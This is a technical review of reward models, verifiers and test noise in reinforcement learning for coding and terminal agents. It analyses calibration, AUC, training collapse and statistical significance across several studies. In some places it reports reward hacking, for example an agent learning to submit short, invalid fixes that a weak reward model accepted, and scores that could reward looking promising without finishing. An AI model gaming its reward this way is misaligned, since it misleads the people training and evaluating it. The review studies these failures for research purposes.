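The ratio of successes to failures in the training data greatly affected calibration but barely affected AUC or selection from 32 attempts (RM@32), as expected. A classifier trained on one success for every eight failures learns to predict success about 11% of the time, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds about 67% of the time. That mismatch alone could produce an ECE of around 0.5, and the measured value was 0.541. AUC and RM@32 depend on the order of the scores, which hardly changes because the mismatch mostly lowers all the scores together. So the wrong training mix can make a reward model's calibration terrible while leaving it about as good at telling attempts apart.

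By choosing among 32 attempts, the final SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Its gain was much smaller in the later test on Nemotron's attempts.

### Two verifiers with the same selection gain

Before building the final model, Shum and colleagues trained two smaller reward models, verifiers A and B, and used each to train an agent.

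| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of the attempts | Qwen models and Claude | Claude only |
| Source of the tasks | Several collections | SWE-rebench only |
| Gain from selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Agent's training | Improved smoothly | Became unstable, then collapsed |

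A developer who looked only at selection would have considered the two equally good, since they differed by 0.2 points, or one task in 500. As with chat models, a reward model that did well at selection didn't always work well in training.

Two verifiers can also have similar pooled AUC but differ in how many tasks their picks solve. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an older verifier from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, against 0.783 for the final SWE-RM, but its picks solved only 51.2% of the tasks, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM. The older verifier was built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, which may explain its poor picks.

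Why training with verifier B collapsed is less clear. B was worse than A on both AUC and ECE, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The cause of B's low AUC is also unclear. In the separate ablations, using a 1:4 ratio lowered AUC by about 0.015, using only Claude's attempts lowered it by about 0.025, and using only SWE-rebench didn't lower it. These drops total about 0.04, less than half of the 0.095 gap between A and B. The rest could come from an interaction between the choices or from chance differences between training runs.

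Some evidence suggests that B was also worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, which matters most for group-relative training. Shum and colleagues plotted both verifiers' scores for 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. A mostly gave high scores to the successes and low scores to the failures, while B's scores for the two overlapped. Eight tasks is a small sample, though, and the paper doesn't report within-task accuracy for either verifier.

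A single collapse is also weak evidence against a reward model, because training can collapse even when the reward is sound. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14B model trained to fix bugs, with passing the tests as its only reward. Within 30 steps, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are) fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. That run used plain GRPO on only about 280 tasks, with no KL penalty. SWE-RM's training had no KL penalty either, although it had other safeguards. Verifier B may have caused the collapse by itself, or it may have triggered it in a run that was already unstable. Repeating both runs a few times would help show which.

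### Four agents with different rewards

The main experiment trained one policy in four ways. The policy was fine-tuned on example attempts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is also SWE-RM's base model. Training ran for about 100 steps, with 16 attempts per task and up to 100 rounds of interaction per attempt. It used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits how far the probability of a whole attempt can move, rather than the probability of each token. Like standard GRPO, GSPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

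The run that combined both sources of feedback used the reward

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+s_i & \text{if the tests pass}\\ s_i & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail}\\ s_i-0.5 & \text{if the agent doesn't finish}\end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is SWE-RM's score. Since $s_i$ is at most 1, an attempt that passes can never earn less than one that fails.

Another run used only the tests, and a third used only SWE-RM. The fourth used only a poorly calibrated reward model, which Shum and colleagues describe as similar to SWE-RM at selection but worse on AUC and calibration.

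On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with tests and SWE-RM solved 54.8% of the tasks, and the agent trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. The agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but then fell behind the combined run. The team also tried the four agents on other benchmarks, with these success rates in percent:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
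|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500. Each agent attempted each task once, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Results can still vary between runs, because small numerical differences in the software and hardware can change a token and then everything after it.

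*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even with greedy decoding. If both of SWE-RM's figures vary that much, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The observed lead is only about 1.4 times that, before counting any variation between training runs.

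The lead is more believable than that because the combined reward was ahead during much of training, not just at one checkpoint, and also led on all four other benchmarks. But these results all come from the same two training runs, so one run may have been luckier.

Even if the lead is real, SWE-RM's scores may not fully explain it. The combined reward also subtracts 0.5 for unfinished attempts. The description of the tests-only reward includes no such penalty, and learning to finish on time could add a point or two by itself.

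### How many Terminal-Bench tasks separate the agents?

The Terminal-Bench results bear most directly on terminal agents, but they are based on very few tasks. The four scores exactly fit the 80 tasks that Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists for version 1.0:

$$\tfrac{26}{80}=32.5\%,\qquad \tfrac{25}{80}=31.25\%,\qquad \tfrac{24}{80}=30.0\%,\qquad \tfrac{12}{80}=15.0\%$$

They don't fit the 89 tasks of version 2.0, where 27 solved tasks would give 30.3% and 26 would give 29.2%.

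Of the top three agents, the one trained with tests and SWE-RM solved 26 tasks, the one trained with SWE-RM alone solved 25, and the one trained with tests alone solved 24. The two-task gap between the first and third has a standard error of about six tasks, so these results can't show whether SWE-RM helped on terminal work.

The gap to the poorly calibrated model is much larger. Comparing 24 solved tasks with 12, the standard error is

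$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{80}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{80}}\approx 0.065$$

so the gap of 15 percentage points is about 2.3 standard errors. The fairer comparison is with the agent trained on SWE-RM alone, since neither of those two runs used test results. That gap is 13 tasks, or about 2.5 standard errors. The agent also did far worse on the three other benchmarks, which makes bad luck in the evaluation an unlikely explanation.

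This is the best available evidence that a bad reward model produces a worse terminal agent, but it rests on one bad reward model and apparently one training run. The table also omits the policy's score before training, so we can't tell whether the bad reward model made the agent worse at terminal tasks or just failed to improve it.

### Was calibration to blame?

Shum and colleagues conclude that a training reward needs good discrimination and reliable calibration, and they label the failed run by its calibration. But the reward model in that run also differed from SWE-RM in almost every other way. It learned from 5,000 trajectories instead of about 100,000, with one success for every two failures instead of two successes for every failure. All its training trajectories came from Claude, and all its tasks from SWE-rebench. Any of these differences could have made it worse at telling good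 attempts from bad ones. The paper doesn't report the model's AUC or ECE, so we don't know how much worse it was.

The reward models trained at 2:1 and 1:8 in the ratio experiment would have been a better test of calibration's effect on training, but Shum and colleagues report no agent trained with either. The two models had very different calibration (an ECE of 0.121 against 0.541 on Qwen3-Coder-Max) but similar AUC and nearly equal selection results. If an agent trained with the 1:8 model had done much worse than one trained with the 2:1 model, that would have been good evidence that calibration matters.

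A simpler test would keep SWE-RM but distort its scores, for instance by replacing $s$ with $s^3$. This ruins the calibration without changing the order of the attempts. Halving the scores wouldn't work when SWE-RM is the only reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the change.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a cleaner design, though it studies agents that operate phones. It trained the same 7B policy with each of three language models as the judge and kept all the training settings identical, so only the source of the reward varied. The judges still differ in more than their accuracy.

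### Errors in the theoretical argument

SWE-RM tries to derive the importance of calibration mathematically in an appendix. Let $g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the change in the policy's weights that makes attempt $\tau$ more likely. On average, training on the reward model's scores $s$ moves the weights along $\mathbb E[s\,g]$, and training on the true outcomes $y$ moves them along $\mathbb E[y\,g]$. The paper states that these two averages are equal if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that $\mathbb E[y\mid s]=s$.

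This is wrong, because attempts with the same score can have different outcomes and push the policy in different directions. The correct formula for the difference is

$$\mathbb E[y\,g]-\mathbb E[s\,g]=\mathbb E\big[(\mathbb E[y\mid s]-s)\,g\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(y,g\mid s)\big]$$

If the score is calibrated, the first term on the right is zero. The second term remains and reflects everything about success that the score does not capture.

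A reward model that gives every attempt the same score shows how large this second term can be. Suppose a policy makes two kinds of attempt equally often, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. Let $g$ be $+\tfrac12$ for the successful kind and $-\tfrac12$ for the other. Training on the true outcomes gives an average update of

$$\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0\cdot\big(-\tfrac12\big)=0.25$$

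A reward model that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the attempts succeed. Its average update is

$$\tfrac12\cdot0.5\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0.5\cdot\big(-\tfrac12\big)=0$$

so the policy learns nothing. Calibration without discrimination is worthless for training.

The appendix also claims that miscalibration always makes the updates noisier. Write the update as $g^{*}+\delta$, where $g^{*}=\mathbb E[y\mid s]\,g$ is what calibrated scores would produce and $\delta$ is the change that miscalibration causes. Then

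$$\mathrm{Var}[g^{*}+\delta]=\mathrm{Var}[g^{*}]+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g^{*},\delta)$$

From this, the appendix concludes that the total is always at least $\mathrm{Var}[g^{*}]$. That fails whenever the covariance is below $-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$.

If a reward model scores every attempt at exactly half its true chance of success, an attempt with an 80% chance gets 0.4 and one with a 40% chance gets 0.2. Each update then points in the same direction as it would with calibrated scores, but is half as large and has a quarter of the variance. A trainer that divides by the group's standard deviation, as SWE-RM's does, removes the difference in size too.

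A separate problem with the appendix is that it treats $1-\text{AUC}$ as the share of success–failure pairs that push training the wrong way, but nearly all the pairs in a pooled AUC compare attempts at different tasks. Group-relative training only compares attempts at the same task, so the argument would work much better with within-task accuracy.

Calibration can still matter when the reward adds SWE-RM's score to the test result, because the size of the scores determines how much the reward model counts relative to the tests. But if two reward models rank and space the attempts at each task equally well, the theory gives no reason to prefer the better calibrated one.

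### Other experiments on code

*SWE-World* (2026) reports another collapse, and its two reward models are easier to compare. It trains bug-fixing agents without running any code from the software projects. One language model imitates the output of the agent's commands. Another acts as the reward model. It reads the patch and the tests, predicts the test report, and then marks the patch as pass or fail.

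This reward model has two versions, one that reasons in writing before it predicts the report and one that doesn't. With equal training data, the reasoning version was 71.2% accurate and the other 57.8%. In reinforcement learning with the reasoning version, the reward rose steadily, and a 32B agent went from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified. With the other version, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter after step 20 because it had learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the reward model accepted.

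*SWE-World* reports precision and recall for its final reward models that imply about 55% of the test attempts had succeeded. If the version without reasoning was tested on the same attempts, its 57.8% accuracy was only slightly better than it would have been by always answering "pass". The experiment shows that an almost uninformative reward model is dangerous when it is the only reward, but it provides little evidence about the difference between a decent reward model and a good one.

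The most useful comparison is in *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), although it involves models that write a whole program in one go instead of agents. *CodeScaler* trained two Qwen3 models on 24,000 programming problems, and the reward came from either tests or one of three reward models. The table shows the average score on four coding benchmarks.

| Reward | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
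| None (before training) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM, made for code | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler, their own | 38.56 | 43.35 |

All three reward models improved the policy, and they ranked in the same order for both sizes. The differences between them are large compared with those among decent chat reward models. CodeScaler also beat earlier reward models by 3.3 points on the code section of RM-Bench, an accuracy benchmark, so here the more accurate reward model also gave better training results. When Zhu and colleagues expanded the training set to 44,000 problems, the run with Skywork collapsed, and they reported its best checkpoint from before the collapse.

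But CodeScaler had advantages besides accuracy. Its training data came from the 8B model's attempts at the same 24,000 problems during earlier reinforcement learning, and so included both the problems and the policy's typical mistakes. Its reward was also zero for any program with invalid syntax, and Zhu and colleagues credit part of its success to safeguards like this.

How much harm a poor reward model can do seems to depend on whether the tests remain part of the reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) kept the tests and had the policy rank its own failed attempts at each task, with the correct solution for reference. The ranking could add or subtract at most 0.15, too little for a failed attempt to score higher than a successful one. Training with this reward raised a 14B agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 33.2%, averaged over three evaluation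 runs, and raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in all three configurations tested.

They then replaced the rankings with random numbers in the same range, which is about as bad as a reward model can get without being systematically wrong. The agent scored 30.9%, about the same as with tests alone. The random bonus lowered the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in three tries from 45.0% to 42.8%, but training didn't collapse. In the SWE-RM and *SWE-World* experiments, by contrast, the poor reward model was the only reward, so nothing corrected its mistakes.

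## Can a reward that often disagrees with the tests train a better agent?

A reward like this did train a better agent in one bug-fixing experiment. Yao and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that ranked attempts the same way as the tests only 60.9% of the time. The agent solved slightly more new tasks than one trained on the tests themselves. But a much stronger model had used test results to build the reward. The reward also scored unfinished attempts, where disagreeing with the final tests isn't always a mistake.

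### How Contextual Early Reward works

The method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), starts with a preparation stage. Yao and colleagues collected old attempts at each training task, cut them off at turn 40 (a turn is one action and the output that comes back), and recorded how each had done on the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the attempts that led to success with those that led to failure, then wrote a rubric for the task, a weighted list of criteria with a five-level scale for each. A search then adjusted the weights so that the rubric's scores matched the tests' ordering of the old attempts as often as possible.

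During training, the agent makes eight attempts at a task and stops each one at turn 40, finished or not. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores every attempt on each criterion and points to evidence in the attempt. The score of attempt $i$ is the weighted average

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,r_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is its score on criterion $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion.

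CER skips a group if the judge finds the eight attempts materially indistinguishable. It also skips a group if the scores differ too little, which it measures by the average range

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(\max_i r_{ik}-\min_i r_{ik})}{\sum_k w_k}<0.18$$

Suppose a rubric gives weight 3 to finding the cause of the bug and weight 1 to running a test after the edit. If all eight attempts score the same on the first criterion and the largest difference on the second is 0.5, the weighted average range is 0.125 and CER skips the group. If the attempts also differ by up to 0.25 on the first criterion, the weighted average range is 0.31 and CER keeps the group.

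CER updates the policy on the centred scores of the remaining groups, without dividing by the standard deviation. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in TMax.

Stopping every attempt at the same turn is necessary. In a separate check, Yao and colleagues had Nemotron 3 Ultra score 500 attempts every ten turns. The average score rose from 0.43 at turn 10 to 0.85 at turn 100, even though the attempts' final results were the same throughout. A trainer that compared a short attempt with a long one would therefore mostly reward length.

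### Results on bug fixing

Yao and colleagues split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three ways, each with 250 tasks for training, 50 for choosing a checkpoint and 200 for the final test. They mostly kept tasks from the same software project on one side of each split. The policy, Qwen 3.5 9B, attempted every test task eight times.

| Reward | Part of the attempt used for updates | New tasks solved |
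|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 44.5% |
| Tests | All of it | 49.7% |
| Tests | First 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Rubric | First 40 turns | 51.6% |

Updating on the first 40 turns alone doesn't explain the gain, since the agent trained that way with test rewards (third row) did no better than the one trained on whole attempts.

CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens than full training on the tests over the same 384 steps, even counting the judge's tokens. That figure leaves out the preparation stage, which includes old attempts, test runs and rubric writing. Developers can spread that work over many uses of the rubrics, but not if they train only one agent.

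The rubric's lead of 1.9 points is small. The 95% intervals are ±1.1 points for full test rewards and ±0.9 for the rubric, so with evaluation noise alone, the lead could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.3 points. These intervals omit variation between training runs, and each reward had only one run per split. The lead was 3.0 points on the first split but averaged only about 1.4 on the other two. It is safer to conclude that the rubric did about as well as the tests than that it did better.

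Even a tie is surprising given how often the two rewards disagreed. Tuning the weights had raised agreement with the tests from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 held-out pairs, but these pairs were not fully independent because the same attempts also appeared in the pairs used for tuning. During training, agreement averaged 60.9% over 21,938 pairs, counting ties as errors, and ranged from 53.9% to 70.1%. Some drop was likely because the policy was changing and no longer produced the kind of attempts the rubrics came from.

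### Why a noisy reward may have kept up

If every gap between two scores has the same size, a reward that agrees with the tests on 60.9% of pairs with one success and one failure pushes the agent towards the success in those pairs and away from it in the other 39.1%. The net push towards success is 21.8% of what a reward in full agreement would give. If the disagreements were random errors, learning with CER should have been much slower than learning with the tests. It wasn't, so something must have made up for the disagreements.

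One possible explanation is that CER can use more of its groups. The test-trained run discarded 34.3% of its groups because every attempt in the group earned the same reward, while the CER run discarded 9.9%. This accounts for part of the saving in tokens, but it explains the final score less well, because both trainers replace discarded groups by sampling again and so have learned from roughly the same number of attempts at a given step.

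They differ in which tasks they learn from. In 40.5% of the groups that CER trained on, all eight attempts passed or all eight failed. The rubric could still score an attempt that reproduced the bug and found the faulty module higher than one that browsed unrelated files. If such distinctions are sound, the agent learns something from them that it can't learn from pass/fail results. Yao and colleagues didn't train an agent on the rubric with these groups removed, so we don't know how much the groups contributed.

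A small task pool makes this advantage larger. With 250 training tasks, the test-trained agent's validation score stopped improving after 128 to 256 steps. TMax originally trained on thousands of tasks. With that many, a trainer that discards one group can easily find another with mixed results, so CER may have no lead.

The rubrics may also have passed on knowledge from a stronger model. Some of the criteria nearly describe the fix. One for a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, requires the agent to copy a computed matrix into its block instead of overwriting that block with ones. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) likewise proposes rubrics that can name the files and functions an agent should look at. A score based on such a criterion gives a 9B model far more information about a failed attempt than a zero does. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that training on rubrics written by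 a relatively weak model without test results couldn't match training on tests. The quality of the rubrics evidently matters, even if agreement with the tests is a poor measure of it.

They also varied the cutoff on the first split, where full test rewards gave 49.7%. Rubrics gave 48.1% when applied at turn 10, 48.3% at turn 20, 49.8% at turn 30 and 52.7% at turn 40. In a sample of attempts by the untrained model, the median first edit came at turn 22 and the median first check of an edit at turn 28. Rubrics applied at turn 10 therefore score little except exploration, yet the agent gained 3.5 points over its starting score of 44.6%. Either good exploration helps a lot, or almost any training on these tasks would produce part of the gain. A run with random scores would help distinguish these explanations, but Yao and colleagues don't report one.

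### Other learned rewards for agents

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained agents with a reward model that judges every step. It votes three times on each step, +1 if the step helps and −1 if it doesn't, and the step's reward is

$$R_i=O+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}S_{ij}$$

where $O$ is +1 or −1 for the final result, $S_{ij}$ is a vote and $\lambda$ is normally 1. The reward model learns at the same time as the agent. A vote earns more when it agrees with the final result and with the other votes on the same step.

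The main experiment used OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking as both the agent and the reward model. In the table, step accuracy measures agreement with the majority vote of a larger model, and outcome accuracy measures how well the step votes predict the final result.

| What changed during training | Familiar tasks solved | New kinds of task solved | Step accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
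|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| Agent and reward model | 49.6% | 20.0% | 88.7% | 57.6% |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 91.3% | 60.4% |

The second and third rows are close to a direct test of whether a better reward model produces a better agent. The agent was slightly better when the reward model kept improving, but only by 0.2 points on new kinds of task. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, the same change raised the agent's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6%, and from 59.3% to 61.8% on unfamiliar tasks. The agent trained on the familiar OSWorld tasks, so its gains there are little evidence of how it would do on new work.

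Wang, Xie and colleagues then removed the final result from the agent's reward, leaving only the improved reward model's votes. On the computer-use tasks, the training curve rose above that of an agent rewarded only by OSWorld's hand-written checks. As with CER, the votes predicted outcomes only modestly better than chance, but the agent learned more from them than from the outcomes. Also as with CER, the reward model had learned from those outcomes.

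Weak outcome prediction is partly to be expected from a reward model that judges single steps, because a sensible step can belong to an attempt that fails later. *RLAnything* reports a direct sign of this tension between judging steps and predicting outcomes. When the ALFWorld reward model was trained with more weight on consistency among its own votes, its step accuracy rose from 51.8% to 57.4%, but its outcome accuracy fell from 62.5% to 60.2%.

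In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose an agent's actions and tests to decide which attempts to train it on. At each step, the 36B agent proposed several actions, and the language model scored them on four criteria: following a sound workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors. The agent carried out the highest-scoring action and continued from there. Huang and colleagues discarded attempts that failed the tests and fine-tuned the agent on 500 that passed.

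On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 28.0% of tasks before this training and 36.6% after training on attempts chosen by the tests alone. With the judge, it solved 39.3% with three candidate actions per step and 42.6% with five. Two versions that judged longer stretches of work reached 40.2% and 40.5%. A stronger agent, which started at 48.0%, fell to 46.8% after training on attempts chosen by the tests alone but reached 50.6% if the judge was also used. That judge was weaker than the agent, solving only 43% of the tasks by itself.

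Agreement with the tests can't measure the judge's quality here, because every attempt in the training data passed. The judge's value came entirely from distinctions that the tests don't make. However, the judge saw the correct patch and could steer the agent towards it, so the training data contained information that the baseline lacked. The gains are also uncertain, because with 500 test tasks, the 6.0-point gain from five candidates is about two standard errors and the 3.8-point gain for the stronger agent is a little over one. And since the agent was fine-tuned on a fixed set of attempts, it couldn't learn to exploit the judge, as it could in reinforcement learning.

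### A judge with 98% accuracy that didn't help

A result from robotics shows the opposite case, high accuracy with no benefit. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, trained several reward models to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed, as a number $p_t$ from 0 to 1. The robot's reward at each point is

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{env}}+\gamma\,p_{t+1}-p_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward for success and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The robot earns a bonus when estimated progress rises and a penalty when it falls.

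Nie and colleagues started all the reward models from the same checkpoint, which had been trained on successful runs to predict progress that rises steadily with time. They trained one version further on these time labels and on picking the successful run from a pair. They trained another on the time labels and on labels that drop when something goes wrong, such as when the robot lets go of a cup. They then used each reward model to train policies on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task.

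| Labels in the second stage | Drops in progress recognised | Range of $p$ within a run | Average success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 41.6% | 0.593 | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time and preferences | 48.6% | 0.568 | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Drops and stalls | 58.9% | 0.002 | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Time, drops and stalls | 54.5% | 0.510 | 36.7% | 74.7% |

The preference model picked the successful run in 98.3% of unseen pairs from the four tasks and in 95.0% of pairs across all ten tasks in the suite. Yet the policies trained with it did no better than those trained with time labels alone, and their average success was about half that of the best version.

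This doesn't show that high accuracy harms training, because the accuracy and the reward came from different outputs of the preference model. Nie and colleagues measured the 98.3% on the output that compares whole runs, but they rewarded the robot with the output that estimates progress. Learning to compare whole runs had taught the model little about whether the last movement helped. For a terminal agent, the equivalent mistake would be to test a reward model on finished attempts and then use it to score each command.

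The model in the third row was best at recognising drops in progress, but all its estimates lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the bonuses were too small for the agent to learn much from them. This is another example of accurate ordering with low reward variance, this time in an algorithm that doesn't standardise rewards within a group.

### What agreement can show about unfinished work

Even a perfect judge of an unfinished attempt would often disagree with the final tests. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success if it continues from one stopped attempt and a 40% chance from another. A perfect judge scores the first higher. When exactly one of them goes on to succeed, the probability that it is the first is

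$$\frac{0.6\times0.6}{0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4}\approx0.69$$

so the best possible agreement is 69%. With chances of 55% and 45%, it is 60%. Depending on how similar the eight attempts were at turn 40, CER's 60.9% could be nearly perfect or quite poor. Yao and colleagues make the underlying point that one completed attempt is a single random draw and doesn't reveal how good the position was. A developer could continue from each stopped attempt many times and count the successes, but for long tasks this would cost more than the early stop saves.

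A perfect early score would in fact be a better reward than the tests for those first turns. Let $h$ be the attempt up to turn 40, $g(h)$ the change in weights that makes those turns more likely, $y$ the final result, and $V(h)$ the chance of success from that point. Since $V(h)$ is the average of $y$ given $h$,

$$\mathbb E[y\,g(h)]=\mathbb E[V(h)\,g(h)]$$

The average update is the same, but using $V(h)$ removes the randomness of what happens after turn 40. Some of the disagreement between the rubric and the tests may come from this randomness, and that part would not harm training.

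Agreement is therefore most informative when it is very low. If it falls to chance level on pairs with different results, the reward probably carries no information about success. Above chance, the same level of agreement can result from luck after the cutoff, random scoring errors, or a consistent bias that the agent will learn to exploit. Agreement also leaves out groups with identical results, which made up two fifths of CER's training.

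A reward for partial work can also change what the agent is aiming for. CER's whole reward is the score at turn 40, so nothing in the formula stops an agent from learning to look promising at turn 40 and then never finish. The robot's bonuses can't do this. Over a run that ends at time $T$, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\gamma\,p_{t+1}-p_t)=\gamma^T p_T-p_0$$

and Nie and colleagues set $p_T$ to zero, which leaves only $-p_0$, the same for every run from the same start. The bonuses guide the robot along the way, but can't make a failed run worth more than a successful one.

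*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives partial credit for written reasoning with a similar guarantee that the best possible policies are the same as when only the final result is rewarded. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard in mathematics, centring step scores separately among right and wrong solutions, because step scores used as absolute rewards can favour fluent but wrong solutions. CER has no such safeguard, so the best evidence that its agents still complete tasks is their success rate on full attempts at new ones.

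## How much do errors in the tests themselves cost?

Random errors in tests mostly slow training down, but errors that consistently favour some kind of wrong solution can ruin it. For terminal agents, the best estimate of how much test errors hurt performance comes from TMax, where repairing faulty tasks added about six points on an easier benchmark and two on a harder one. But training on the unrepaired tasks had already produced most of the agent's improvement.

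### From error rates to learning speed

A test suite is a verifier like any other, so it has an accuracy that we can measure. Let $z$ be 1 if a solution is truly right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be 1 if the tests pass it. The false positive and false negative rates are

$$\text{FP}=\Pr(r=1\mid z=0),\qquad \text{FN}=\Pr(r=0\mid z=1)$$

A right solution earns $1-\text{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns FP. The gap between them is

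$$J=1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's attempts at a task are right. The average reward in a large group is then $\text{FP}+Jp$, and subtracting it gives the average advantages

$$\text{right: } J(1-p),\qquad \text{wrong: } -Jp$$

With perfect tests, the average advantage would be $1-p$ for right attempts and $-p$ for wrong ones, so test errors multiply both by $J$. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7. If a quarter of the attempts are right, the average advantage falls from +0.75 to +0.525 for right attempts and shrinks from −0.25 to −0.175 for wrong ones.

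$J$ also determines the AUC, which for a pass/fail verifier is the average of the share of right solutions it passes and the share of wrong ones it fails:

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\big[(1-\text{FN})+(1-\text{FP})\big]=\frac{1+J}{2}$$

A $J$ of 0.2 therefore means an AUC of 0.6, barely better than a coin toss. If the verifier's errors are random, it still moves the policy in the right direction, with a fifth of the signal that error-free tests would give. At $J=0$ the tests carry no information. Below zero, they reward wrong solutions more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

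### The threshold at J = 0

Rad and colleagues worked out how this plays out over a whole GRPO run. Let $b$ be the share of wrong solutions. In the simplest version of their model, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether wrong solutions die out or take over. The size of $J$ affects only the speed. At $J=0.5$, the model needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point as with perfect tests. It assumes that the policy sometimes finds a right solution.

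They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and flipping test results at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first try, averaged over five training runs per setting. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
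| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

At $J=-0.1$ (an AUC of 0.45), the model lost nearly all its ability. When $J$ was above zero, the model's gain was roughly proportional to $J$, and tests with a $J$ of 0.7 produced 73% of the gain from perfect tests.

The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning has less support. Training stopped after two epochs, with the noisy runs still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would catch up. Their theory also predicts that noise changes the final result when training includes a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting policy. Even without a penalty, slower learning leaves a developer on a fixed budget with a worse agent.

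The two runs at $J=0.3$ suggest that false positives cost more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to a result in their theory about the end of training, where errors fade faster if there are no false negatives. But that result would favour the run with false positives, which did worse. The start of training offers a better explanation. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its learning speed relative to perfect tests is

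$$\frac{J\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=\text{FP}+Jp$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that pass. If every problem had the starting success rate of 12.8%, this would be 0.52 with only false negatives and 0.23 with only false positives. At a success rate of 87.2%, the two numbers would swap. False positives therefore do more harm to an agent that usually fails, as small models do on hard terminal tasks. TMax subtracts the mean without dividing, so there the average signal depends on $J$ alone.

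False positives also harm training on tasks that the agent can't solve. TMax discards a group if all 32 attempts fail. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass in 81% of these groups. The trainer then keeps the group and reinforces the wrong attempts that passed.

### When errors change the result

The formula for $J$ assumes that errors depend only on whether a solution is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

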